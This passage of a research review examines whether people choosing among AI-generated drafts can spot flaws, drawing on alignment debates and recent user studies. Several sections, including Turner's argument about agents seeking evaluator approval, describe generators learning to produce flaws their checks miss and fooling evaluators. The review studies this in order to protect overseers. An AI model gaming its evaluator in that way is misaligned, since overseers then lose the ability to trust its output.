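| 100 times as likely | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 times as likely | 90.9% | 99.9% |

The number of possible letters is the same in every row. Wentworth's conclusion holds in the first row, where the generator picks at random from everything that looks good, but no competent author writes that way. Anyone could turn one sound letter into hundreds of flawed ones by changing the deadline, yet lawyers rarely send those letters.

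The check improves the odds by a factor of 100, the same as moving down one row of the table. So Christiano is right that the evaluator's skill matters even when it is far from perfect. But optimizing for approval can move a generator up the table if flawed letters are more appealing, and a generator trained against the check will learn to produce the flaws that the check misses.

Varied sampling can also move a generator up the table, because a higher temperature makes probabilities more even. If a designer could apply a temperature of 2 to whole letters instead of tokens, a ratio of 10,000 would fall to 100, and the share of sound letters would fall from 91% to 9%. Varying a plan that the generator then carries out competently should be safer than making its probabilities more even.

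One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* thought the worry applied only to AI trained on reviewers' verdicts. An AI that imitates existing research would be no more likely to fool people than the researchers it imitates, if training really produces an imitator. Leike expected that people would eventually be unable to tell good proposals from convincing bad ones on their own, but was fairly optimistic that they could with AI help in finding flaws. Leike also noted that rejecting some good proposals is acceptable because the AI can generate more. A company can likewise reject some good letters, so a "none of these" button is more valuable when the company can pair it with a strict check.

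### How well experts can check

Three of the five remedies hold up particularly well under Christiano's side of the argument. Canaries measure how well people notice at least some flaws, and baselines and contrasting options give them something to compare. Whether that is enough depends on how good the evaluators can get.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this on the kind of work Leike had in mind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research. Four experienced researchers scored each set of three proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences held with strong confidence. It reached 77% on the final 92 pairs, which included only proposals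 whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

How often two researchers agree gives a rough estimate of how often each is right. If each independently favors the better proposal with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 53% then corresponds to being right about 62% of the time, and 77% to about 87%. But the researchers may share mistakes, which would make them agree more often without being right more often.

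These results support Wentworth's doubts about quick judgments and Christiano's view that longer evaluation helps, although part of the improvement came from dropping the less certain judgments. Some disagreements had ordinary causes, such as one person misreading a proposal. AI help may not yet add much on this task, since the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences only 60% of the time. The experiment didn't train the generator to win over these reviewers, so it can't show how they would do against one trained to do so.

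A commenter on Leike's proposal cited cryptography as a warning that informal arguments convince people too easily. Christiano replied that good encryption systems, and attacks on them, are easier to recognize than to invent. The commenter answered that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken a tenth as much effort as learning which attacks a good design must resist, and that even then nobody had proved AES secure. Both can be right, because a reviewer may easily recognize a flaw once somebody points it out but never think to look for it otherwise. An appeal tool that displays the relevant policy clause beside every deadline would therefore help more than one that tells people to read carefully.

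### Flaws that buyers never notice

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Wentworth expects that closely investigating almost any household product would reveal a flaw that makes the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. For example, a chair and screen can hold someone's neck at an awkward angle, but the pain comes hours later and the cause isn't obvious. Because buyers don't notice such flaws in the shop, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

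Several commenters thought Wentworth had changed the question. They argued that even if some flaws are hard to find, finding them isn't necessarily harder than making a better product. Most people can tell whether a chair is comfortable much more easily than they can build one. Wentworth replied that buyers can easily get the qualities they know how to check, but those rarely include everything they care about. With AI, a single hidden flaw could be fatal if safety depends on the feature it affects.

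The claimant can judge an appeal letter's tone in a minute and check its deadline by finding the right clause, but it is much harder to judge whether the letter will persuade the insurer. Wentworth's argument is therefore weakest against remedies that help people choose by taste, such as contrasting a warm letter with a brisk one. It is stronger against any remedy that relies on the claimant to choose the letter most likely to win.

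### Building agents that aim for approval

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to AI agents that search for whichever plan an evaluator will rate highest. Such an agent benefits as much from a plan the evaluator overrates as from one that deserves its rating. If it considers enough plans, it will almost certainly find one that the evaluator badly overrates. Turner would prefer an agent that values the outcome itself, such as making diamonds. Fooling an evaluator would produce no diamonds, so that agent would have no reason to do it. Turner also thinks that slightly wrong values would be less dangerous than a slightly wrong evaluator, because an agent doesn't look for mistakes in its own values.

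In the comments, Rohin Shah mainly questioned whether trying to give an agent the right values is any safer. If its trainers mistakenly reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures and pursue them just as hard. Similarly, a child whose mother tries to teach the value of hard work might learn to value difficulty instead. The child might then take harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades.

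Another commenter replied that training can go wrong for both kinds of agent, but only the agent that aims for high ratings has a reason to fool its evaluator. That seems right, although nobody in the exchange had evidence of how large this extra danger is.

Shah also doubted that an agent becomes safe by considering only two or three plans instead of every possible one, because its safety depends on how it came up with those few. The same is true of a menu of four drafts, which may come from a generator whose training rewarded the most appealing of millions of drafts.

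Turner's argument counts against any menu, whatever its layout, if the generator aims for the selector's approval. It doesn't rule out any of the five remedies for a generator with a different goal. For example, an appeals tool might learn from which past appeals succeeded, though it would then need a separate check for false claims the insurer missed.

### Saying what you want instead of picking

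In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that AI could let people describe what they want instead of choosing from a menu. He and the AI researcher Tantum Collins use the term *lossy bottleneck* for a channel that loses much of what people want to express. For example, diners with elaborate tastes choose from a few dozen standard dishes, and voters with views on many issues choose between two candidates. AI could instead design a meal, a piece of clothing or even a policy to match the preferences people describe in detail. Schneier calls the political version science fiction for now, and warns about privacy and about leaving AI systems to decide what to do without human deliberation.

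By the same reasoning, the insurance claimant could ask for a one-page letter that mentions the missing inspection, then keep editing the draft and requesting changes. Picking one of four drafts conveys at most two bits of information. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so even a short instruction could convey a hundred bits.

Written instructions can convey more than choices, but people may write them badly. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods in an experiment with 267 American adults. Participants first chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, which varied in their prizes and odds. With those choices in view, they then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. They had a reason to write good instructions, because an AI's choices could determine their bonus. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs. One copy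 of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these new choices from the participant's first 13 choices, and another predicted them from the written instructions.

| Information given to the AI | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The lead over participants' own instructions is only three points, though statistically significant, and the instructions improved on knowing nothing by only six points. Two choices predicted as well as the written instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. Two choices from the easy questions, where one lottery was usually clearly better, predicted 68%. This supports deliberate contrast, since a choice with an obvious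 winner reveals little about taste.

The participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, enough to carry perhaps 200 bits, while 13 choices between two options carry at most 13 bits. Limited capacity clearly doesn't explain why the instructions did worse than the choices. Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words, because the AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices.

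The AI predicted 46% of participants better from their choices and 28% better from their instructions, with the rest tied. Participants also had to decide whether the version based on their choices or the one based on their instructions should act for them. When the two differed in accuracy, 56% of participants chose the more accurate one, which was not significantly better than chance. A tool could use both choices and instructions, but it would need a way to handle conflicts between them. When they conflicted, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

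The experiment is good evidence against the claim that picking always reveals less than explaining, but much weaker evidence about menus of polished AI letters. Researchers set the lottery pairs, and nobody optimized them for approval. Every prize and probability was visible, so a lottery could not contain a hidden flaw like an invented deadline. The test also favored choices somewhat, because it used one set of lottery choices to predict another very similar set. Attitudes to risk are also unusually hard to describe, whereas most claimants can ask for a shorter letter.

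Participants also wrote their instructions once, without seeing what the AI did with them, so the experiment didn't test editing or steering. Those methods combine choosing with stating, since a person can react to a draft and then say what to change.

Even so, editing wouldn't protect a claimant from Armstrong's marketing letters. Someone who doesn't know a deadline is false won't ask the AI to correct it. A company that trains its generator to produce drafts people leave unedited is also still optimizing for approval. It would be more useful to instruct the AI to quote the policy clause behind every deadline, so the claimant could look it up.

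## Whether variety on the menu reaches the choice

Editing lets people ask for something the menu lacks, but many tools will still offer a choice of drafts. Supporters of varied sampling and deliberate contrast predict that people's picks will reveal more about their preferences if those drafts differ more. This prediction would gain support if picks from more varied menus differed more from one another, matched people's separately stated preferences more closely, or included fewer inferior options.

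*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that many common training methods struggle to learn how preferences vary between people, because the responses in existing datasets of human choices are too alike. But that doesn't show how much of the extra variety would show up in people's choices if the menu were more varied.

Picks that vary more between people are the weakest evidence that variety on the menu reaches the choice, because mistakes can also make picks vary. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) had 156 students choose among AI-generated drone designs. One problem offered two designs. When students saw only performance figures, almost all picked the design that ranked higher on simulated performance and cost. When they also saw pictures, 55 switched to the lower-ranked design, which looked more conventional. The picks became more varied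 but worse by the simulator's measure. But the pictures may have shown something the simulation didn't measure, such as how easy a drone would be to repair.

### The pull of the middle

*Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (Chen and Jiao, 2026) is the most direct test of menu variety. Chen and Jiao made posters on eight themes by hand because image generators gave them too little control over how much the designs differed. They arranged each theme's posters on a scale from minimal (−3) to busy (+3), and three independent raters checked the order. A varied set of eight had one poster at each step of the scale and a second at the center. A similar set had eight posters between −1 and +1.

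Fifty people aged 18 to 35, most with some design training, saw all 16 sets, each shown as a grid with the posters in random positions. They picked the poster they liked most in one task and the one that best represented the set's overall style in the other. Chen and Jiao counted how often people picked either of two center posters, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

| Task | Center picks, varied sets | Center picks, similar sets |
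|---|---|---|
| Liked most | 56% | 34% |
| Most representative | 66% | 38% |

Both differences were statistically significant. Measured against how much the difference varied from person to person, they were about 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations.

Chen and Jiao explain this by *ensemble perception*, the ability to perceive the average of a group of things, such as the average size of a set of circles, without examining each one. They suggest that people form an impression of the average poster and tend to choose posters close to it, even when asked which they like, and that a wider spread makes the center stand out more. People gave similar reasons for picking center posters and other posters, which is consistent with an influence they don't notice.

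Chen and Jiao acknowledge that the compromise effect, or a general dislike of extremes, could produce the same result. Many people may also like moderately busy posters better than bare or crowded ones. The similar sets contained no bare or crowded posters, so this taste could not have shown up there. If so, people picked similar posters from the varied menus because their tastes agreed, and their picks were informative about what they liked.

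Chen and Jiao's counting method also makes the result weaker than it looks. The similar menus had four posters at the center of the scale, but the researchers counted only two of them as center picks. If the other two were equally popular, about 68% of picks on similar menus were center posters, compared with 56% on varied menus. The other 44% of picks on varied menus could be anywhere from bare to crowded, while no pick on a similar menu could be more than one step from the center. The varied menus may therefore have made the styles people chose more varied, not less.

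The experiment shows that designers can't assume people's picks will vary as much as the options do. Chen and Jiao suggest showing a few options at a time or making the extreme ones more prominent, but they tested neither. Making extreme options more prominent could just replace one bias with another.

### One assistant or two

Variety can also come from using more than one model. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analyzed essays by 247 people, who each wrote one argumentative and one creative essay. Some wrote alone, some had one assistant (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2) that commented on the draft as they wrote, and others had both assistants, with different roles. On the creative essay, for example, one commented on imagination and voice and the other on structure.

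GPT-5.2 scored the essays from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed well with human ratings on a subset. To measure similarity, the researchers had a model extract the main ideas from each essay, then compared the embeddings of ideas from different people's essays on the same prompt.

| Measure | No AI | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay quality, compared with no AI | – | +0.33 | +0.23 |
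| Similarity of ideas between essays | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |

Both kinds of help improved the essays, and neither improved them significantly more than the other. People's ideas became significantly more alike with one assistant, but were about as varied with two as without AI. However, the difference between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065), and all the differences in similarity are small.

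The people with two assistants had both a second model and specialized roles for the models, so either could explain the result. One model playing both roles might work just as well. The writers also weren't choosing from a menu, so the experiment only suggests that more varied help can lead to more varied results.

Participants disagreed about whether they wanted more options. One person with a single assistant received only a few examples and wanted many more to choose from. Another, with two assistants, found it distracting when suggestions popped up from both and felt less sure of their direction. Participants rated one assistant as more helpful than two, and they most often felt overwhelmed or confused with two.

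Kumar and colleagues also ran a mathematics experiment with 315 people, this time using one model, GPT-5.2, for all the AI characters: a tutor and two "peers", one prone to arithmetic slips and the other to conceptual mistakes. People tried two problems, discussed each with the characters and then tried two similar problems alone. Accuracy on the final problems was 42% with no AI, 48% with the peers, 59% with the tutor and 65% with all three.

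The tutor produced a significant benefit, but the peers did not, either alone or alongside the tutor. The experiment had only about half the participants needed to detect small effects, so the peers may have helped a little. Still, seeing conflicting solutions seems to have been much less useful than having the right one explained.

### Options the menu left out

A menu can also hide people's preferences by leaving out the option they want. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option moral dilemmas. One was a compromise between the original options, and the other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in someone the original options left out. People chose one of the added options in 60.4% of the dilemmas where humans wrote them and in 62.2% of those where GPT-5 did.

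These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the shorter menus had hidden a strong preference, because two of the four options were new and random picking would choose one of them half the time. Across both sets of dilemmas, the compromise won about 36% of the time and the reframed option about 25%. Only the compromise beat the 25% expected by chance for each option.

The percentages also count dilemmas rather than individual choices, since five people judged each dilemma and the researchers recorded the majority choice. Only 31 people took part in the two-option and four-option experiments combined. Different people did each experiment, so the results can't show that anyone switched from an original option to a new one. Some people may have chosen the compromise because it was in the middle, although Choi and colleagues report that neither added option was popular in dilemmas about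 safety and security.

The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that two-option menus hide a preference for compromise, but little evidence that they hide a preference for reframing. Choi and colleagues also cite a larger experiment by Guzmán and colleagues on wartime dilemmas, in which 71% of 1,745 people chose a compromise at least once. A stronger test would show people the two original options and ask whether they want something else before revealing the added options.

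AI judges may remove useful variety before people see it. Choi and colleagues tested 15 language models, which chose the added options 41% of the time when humans had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. People chose the two kinds at nearly the same rate. The human and GPT-5 additions belonged to different dilemmas, which could explain some of the gap between the models' rates. A company that lets a model choose which options people see should still check whether it is discarding human-written ones that people would like.

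### Longer menus

Adding options is the simplest way to add variety, but it gives people more to read. *Choice overload* is the idea that too many options lead people to make worse choices, enjoy choosing less or give up. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) repeats Apple's advice against offering too many options.

Xu and colleagues' drone experiment is consistent with this advice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of menu size. People chose among 2, 8 or 16 designs, and found the best one less often with 8 or 16 than with 2. Someone guessing would also do worse with more designs, choosing correctly 50% of the time with 2 and about 6% with 16. Each menu size was also used for a different problem, and the problems with longer menus may have been harder. They recommend limiting the number of options, but say that researchers still need to test menu size directly.

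Their data also show how far picks spread out on a longer menu. As with the Vendi score, taking the exponential of the entropy of the picks gives an effective number of designs chosen. When the 127 engineering students saw both figures and pictures, this number was about 5.4 with eight designs and 7.2 with 16. Doubling the menu therefore increased the spread of picks by only about a third. (The paper makes the picks look more uniform than they were, because it calculates entropy with natural logarithms but gives the maximum in bits.)

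A long menu doesn't guarantee varied choices if an AI does the choosing. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people who could see all 150 options in a category, such as movies, with language-model agents that chose for them. The agents' choices were less distinctive and less diverse than the people's own.

### When the answers disagree

If two options contradict each other, for example by giving different deadlines, people can tell that something needs checking. Studies of whether such disagreement helps people reject bad answers have had mixed results.

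In the main experiment of *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 people each made 50 predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After a first guess, they saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each of which was right 70% of the time. Final answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one when people predicted income (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and whether someone would want a second date (medians of 68% and 64%), but not significantly so when they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Five advisers did not help significantly more than one on any task.

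Disagreement made people less willing to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The table shows how often people in the three-adviser group gave up their own income prediction for the majority's.

| Majority's answer | All three advisers agreed | One adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 46% |
| Wrong | 79% | 40% |

A single dissenter roughly halved both rates, so people became more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. On the other two tasks, a dissenter reduced switching to wrong answers somewhat more than switching to right ones, so disagreement may have helped a little there. With five advisers, people's accuracy improved after they saw a four-to-one split, but not significantly after a three-to-two split. Some participants said disagreement confused them.

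Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that showing people separate AI verdicts can persuade them more when the verdicts agree than it helps them when the verdicts disagree. They had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI. Half saw only its overall verdict. The other half also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the car's specifications. Seeing the separate verdicts made people follow correct advice more often (75% of the time versus 70%) but reject wrong advice less often (36% versus 42%).

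In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d') stayed at about 0.3, while the criterion rose from 0.36 to 0.51. People needed more evidence before rejecting the advice but were no better at spotting mistakes. The rise in the criterion came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. When they disagreed, showing the verdicts did not change people's decisions.

However, Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Because agreement was unrelated to accuracy, people were right not to treat disagreement as a warning, but they should not have treated agreement as proof. Showing disagreement could be more useful in a system where it does signal a likely mistake.

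*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from inconsistencies within an explanation. Explanations made people rely more on AI answers, including wrong ones, but inconsistencies reduced their reliance on wrong answers. These may help more than a split vote because the reader can see which statement to check.

If people are persuaded when several options agree, whether or not the options are right, four letters with the same false deadline could be worse for the insurance claimant than one. Varying the tone of the letters wouldn't prevent this if the model repeats the mistake in all four.

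### An experiment that could settle it

Variety on a short menu probably affects what people choose when the options differ in something people care about and can easily see, such as whether a letter is firm or conciliatory. It is less likely to when people have to skim many options, or when most people prefer whatever is in the middle. If the options differ in quality, people also need a way to find out which one is wrong. These conclusions are tentative because none of these experiments tested whether people's picks from a varied menu of AI drafts match what they say they want elsewhere.

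A better experiment would randomly give people who need a letter either four similar drafts or four that range from conciliatory to threatening. The two sets would need equal quality ratings from experts. A week later, each person would choose between a firm letter and a conciliatory one for a new problem. If variety makes picks more informative, the first pick should predict the second better for people who saw the varied menu. With about 390 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% correct predictions, the same as guessing, and 60%.

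A third group would see a menu that starts at firm and becomes more threatening, which puts the middle letter from the first varied menu at one end. People who want that letter should pick it from either menu, while people who tend to pick the middle option will choose a harsher one. The researchers could also put a false deadline in one randomly chosen draft on every menu, and warn people about it before they send anything. If people avoid that draft no more often on the varied menus than on the similar ones, variety has helped them express their taste but not judge quality.

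## Whether the weak point is the menu or the person choosing

Someone may send the letter with the false deadline because they don't check it, because they can't tell from the policy that it is wrong, or because they assume the AI got it right. Bonuses, delays and canaries might help a person who could find the flaw but doesn't look, but they do little for someone who can't follow an insurance policy. A person who trusts the AI too much may need a warning, or a chance to work out an answer before seeing the AI's.

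Experiments can partly separate these causes. If people do a task well alone but badly with AI advice, they don't lack the knowledge. If they do better when paid more, they weren't trying as hard as they could. If they accept an answer more readily because it is labeled as coming from an AI, misplaced trust is at least part of the problem.

### Effort and pay

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables and marked the AI's figure for each as correct or incorrect. The researchers chose the figures, so they controlled which ones were wrong. They randomly picked some workers who had to type the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, and some who could earn a bonus. Half the workers saw three wrong figures first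 and half saw three right ones, but this made no difference to how they judged the rest. The scores come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

Workers who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but this difference disappeared in a model that controlled for workers' characteristics. The extra typing therefore seems to have made workers more reluctant to reject a figure without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

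If a letter-writing tool makes claims managers type the correct deadline whenever they report a false one, they will probably report fewer, and the canary results would then understate how many they notice. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's output and another correct it. A "none of these" button has the same weakness if pressing it means writing the letter oneself, so it should bring up new drafts instead. Having managers write their own draft first avoids the problem, because they do that work whatever they choose later.

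The bonus had no meaningful effect, but it was small. It paid £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of workers, an average of about 7.5 pence per worker, on top of £1.95 for the task. Beck's team acknowledges that the bonus may have been too low, but also suspects that workers were already trying and that the difficulty of the task limited their accuracy.

Pay did matter in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where higher stakes made people's answers more accurate when AI advice was available, but not when it wasn't. Higher stakes also made people more willing to say "I don't know", although having AI advice available nearly eliminated that answer. A "none of these" button beside four finished letters may likewise get little use. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), the effect of incentives on people who make decisions with AI is largely unexplored,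 so it is too early to rule out pay as a remedy. Effort clearly plays some part, since the cognitive forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Knowledge

In Beck's experiment, the knowledge a task required affected workers' accuracy far more than pay or typing did. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, even though every screen included a summary of those rules. In one table, the AI's figure was correct, but only 21% of workers judged it correctly, which required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity. There were only ten tables, so each percentage depends on very few examples, but a gap of about 50 points is hard to dismiss.

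In an insurance appeal letter, two swapped digits in the claim number are easier to catch than a real policy clause that doesn't apply to the claimant's kind of water damage. Displaying the policy text beside the letter would help the claimant catch a false deadline, but it would help much less with a clause they can read and still misunderstand.

Some of the optimism about people checking AI comes from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the conversations in *Confirmation Bias*. On factual questions, people sent fewer messages when they answered correctly (4.5 on average) than when they answered incorrectly (5.6), and they did best when they sent none. Recchia's team suggests that many people answered the questions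 they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

That strategy can beat the model without any skill at judging its answers, but the advantage shrinks as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model alone would get a share m of those right. The pair then beats the model by

gain = k · (1 − m)

If the person knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 70% of those questions right, the gain is 9 percentage points. If a newer model gets 95% of them right, the gain falls to 1.5 points, even though the person knows as much as before.

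The conversations don't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations. The strategy can't explain why people with the model beat the model alone on a second task, about long stories they had no time to read. The reanalysis therefore explains at most part of the original success.

Recchia's team then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could answer these questions unaided. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right 75% of the time. Participants knew it was usually right but sometimes wrong.

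In the first experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, before answering. Half of them only questioned it and were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. The other half first read the model's arguments for both answers and were right 73% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the model's 75%. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025) by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, adds that reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. This modestly supports using deliberate contrast to judge quality, because the researchers hadn't planned that comparison and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

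The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, and neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. The list may have failed because its questions were mediocre. Experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

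Money didn't make up for the missing knowledge either. In the first experiment, telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect. However, the bonus depended on whether an AI did much better by imitating their questioning, and nobody earned it. Partway through the second experiment, the researchers introduced a bonus of $15 per correct answer, on top of a basic rate of $17.50. Groups with this bonus averaged 74–75% accuracy, and groups without it averaged 72–74%. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time, so the comparison is rough.

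In both experiments, people recorded their own answer before seeing the model's, which is a light version of drafting first. Everyone did this, so the experiments can't show whether it helped, but it clearly didn't give people the knowledge they lacked. In the first experiment, only 55% of these initial answers were right, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a canary test could reveal that a manager misses clauses that don't apply, and its feedback might teach them to spot a few, but it wouldn't teach them insurance law.

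A company could ask an expert to check the letters, though general expertise may not be enough. DHInsights reports on experiments in which doctors seemed no better than lay people at spotting an AI's classification errors.

### Trust

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested experts on a task where the right answer was easy to work out. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's five answers, already marked right or wrong, with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair score was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw one right answer, so the fair score was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The suggested score was labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own scores.

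| Suggested score | Average distance from the fair score, colleague label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (p = 0.003) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (p = 0.685) |

The AI label increased the distance from the fair score by 22% when the suggested score was too harsh, but made no significant difference when it was too lenient. Even teachers who thought the suggestion came from a colleague ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair score, when the suggestion itself was only 3 points off, so misplaced trust in AI explains a fairly small part of the failure. The suggested score may have anchored the teachers, or they may have rushed, since the survey took about seven minutes and earned €0.50 for charity.

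The researchers explain the effect by suggesting that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own score. The results are also hard to reconcile, because the paper attributes much of the effect to a belief that the AI was more able, yet reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both cases. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

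This experiment supports drafting first more than Recchia's experiments do, because the teachers had all the information they needed. A teacher who scored the exercise before seeing the 5 could have counted four right answers and written down 8. Goulas and colleagues didn't test this, and people sometimes abandon a correct answer when an AI disagrees, but drafting first could still help when people can do the task alone.

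A simpler response to misplaced trust is to warn people. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants sorted pictures of fictional tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested the right label for 50 of 60 pictures and the wrong one for the other ten, which all had the same narrow majority. Participants then sorted 25 more pictures without the AI. The table shows how often they mislabeled the kind of picture the AI got wrong.

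| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

The 4% error rate in the last row shows that people could do this task. The AI's advice made them worse at it, and some kept making the AI's mistake after the advice stopped.

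The warnings helped less consistently than the paper's title suggests. The general warning significantly reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third it made no significant difference while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, people who had used it without a warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while people who had seen the warning did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. They also recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, although the first experiment found no significant difference between the two wordings.

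In the first experiment, people who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they still followed many of its wrong suggestions. A warning that names the likely mistake, such as "This tool sometimes invents deadlines", might therefore work better than a general one. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou similarly argues that people need to learn how and when their own judgment is likely to go wrong. The researchers are developing training on this for teachers.

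Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted workers' performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers who had been more sceptical of AI in an earlier survey caught more wrong figures and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct ones. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a tendency to reject figures helped accuracy. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same tendency could lower it. More than half of the workers also hadn't taken the survey, so the result is weak evidence for hiring sceptics.

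Some experts trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Warning such experts that AI makes mistakes could make their decisions worse.

### From one suggestion to a menu

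In most of these experiments, people judged a single suggestion. With a menu, the selector can reject a flawed letter by clicking on another one, so the effort of typing a correction matters less. The other letters can also provide a clue to the error, as the arguments for both answers may have done in Recchia's first experiment, but they don't if all four contain the same false deadline.

General trust in the AI also matters less for choosing between its letters, because it applies to all of them. Suppose a selector must choose between a sound letter and a flawed one that are equally appealing otherwise, and takes the one with fewer signs of a flaw. In the standard signal detection model, the chance of choosing the sound letter is

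P(sound) = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. A d' of 1.1, like that of the experts who reviewed ratings of teaching videos, gives 78%. A d' of 0.3, like that of the people who judged used cars, gives 58%. The criterion doesn't appear in the formula. If a warning only makes the selector more suspicious of everything, they may press "none of these" more often, but they will be no better at finding the sound letter. It helps with that choice only if it makes them check more carefully or tells them what to look for.

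A company could use its canaries to learn which problem its own staff have. After a manager picks a letter with a planted flaw, the system could tell them that one of the four letters contains an error and let them look again with the policy open. A manager who now finds the flaw probably hadn't looked properly or had trusted the AI too much. One who still can't find it needs training, clearer evidence beside each letter or help from an expert. The system should also show the same message after some menus where the manager avoided the canary. Otherwise, the message would reveal that the flaw is in the letter they picked.
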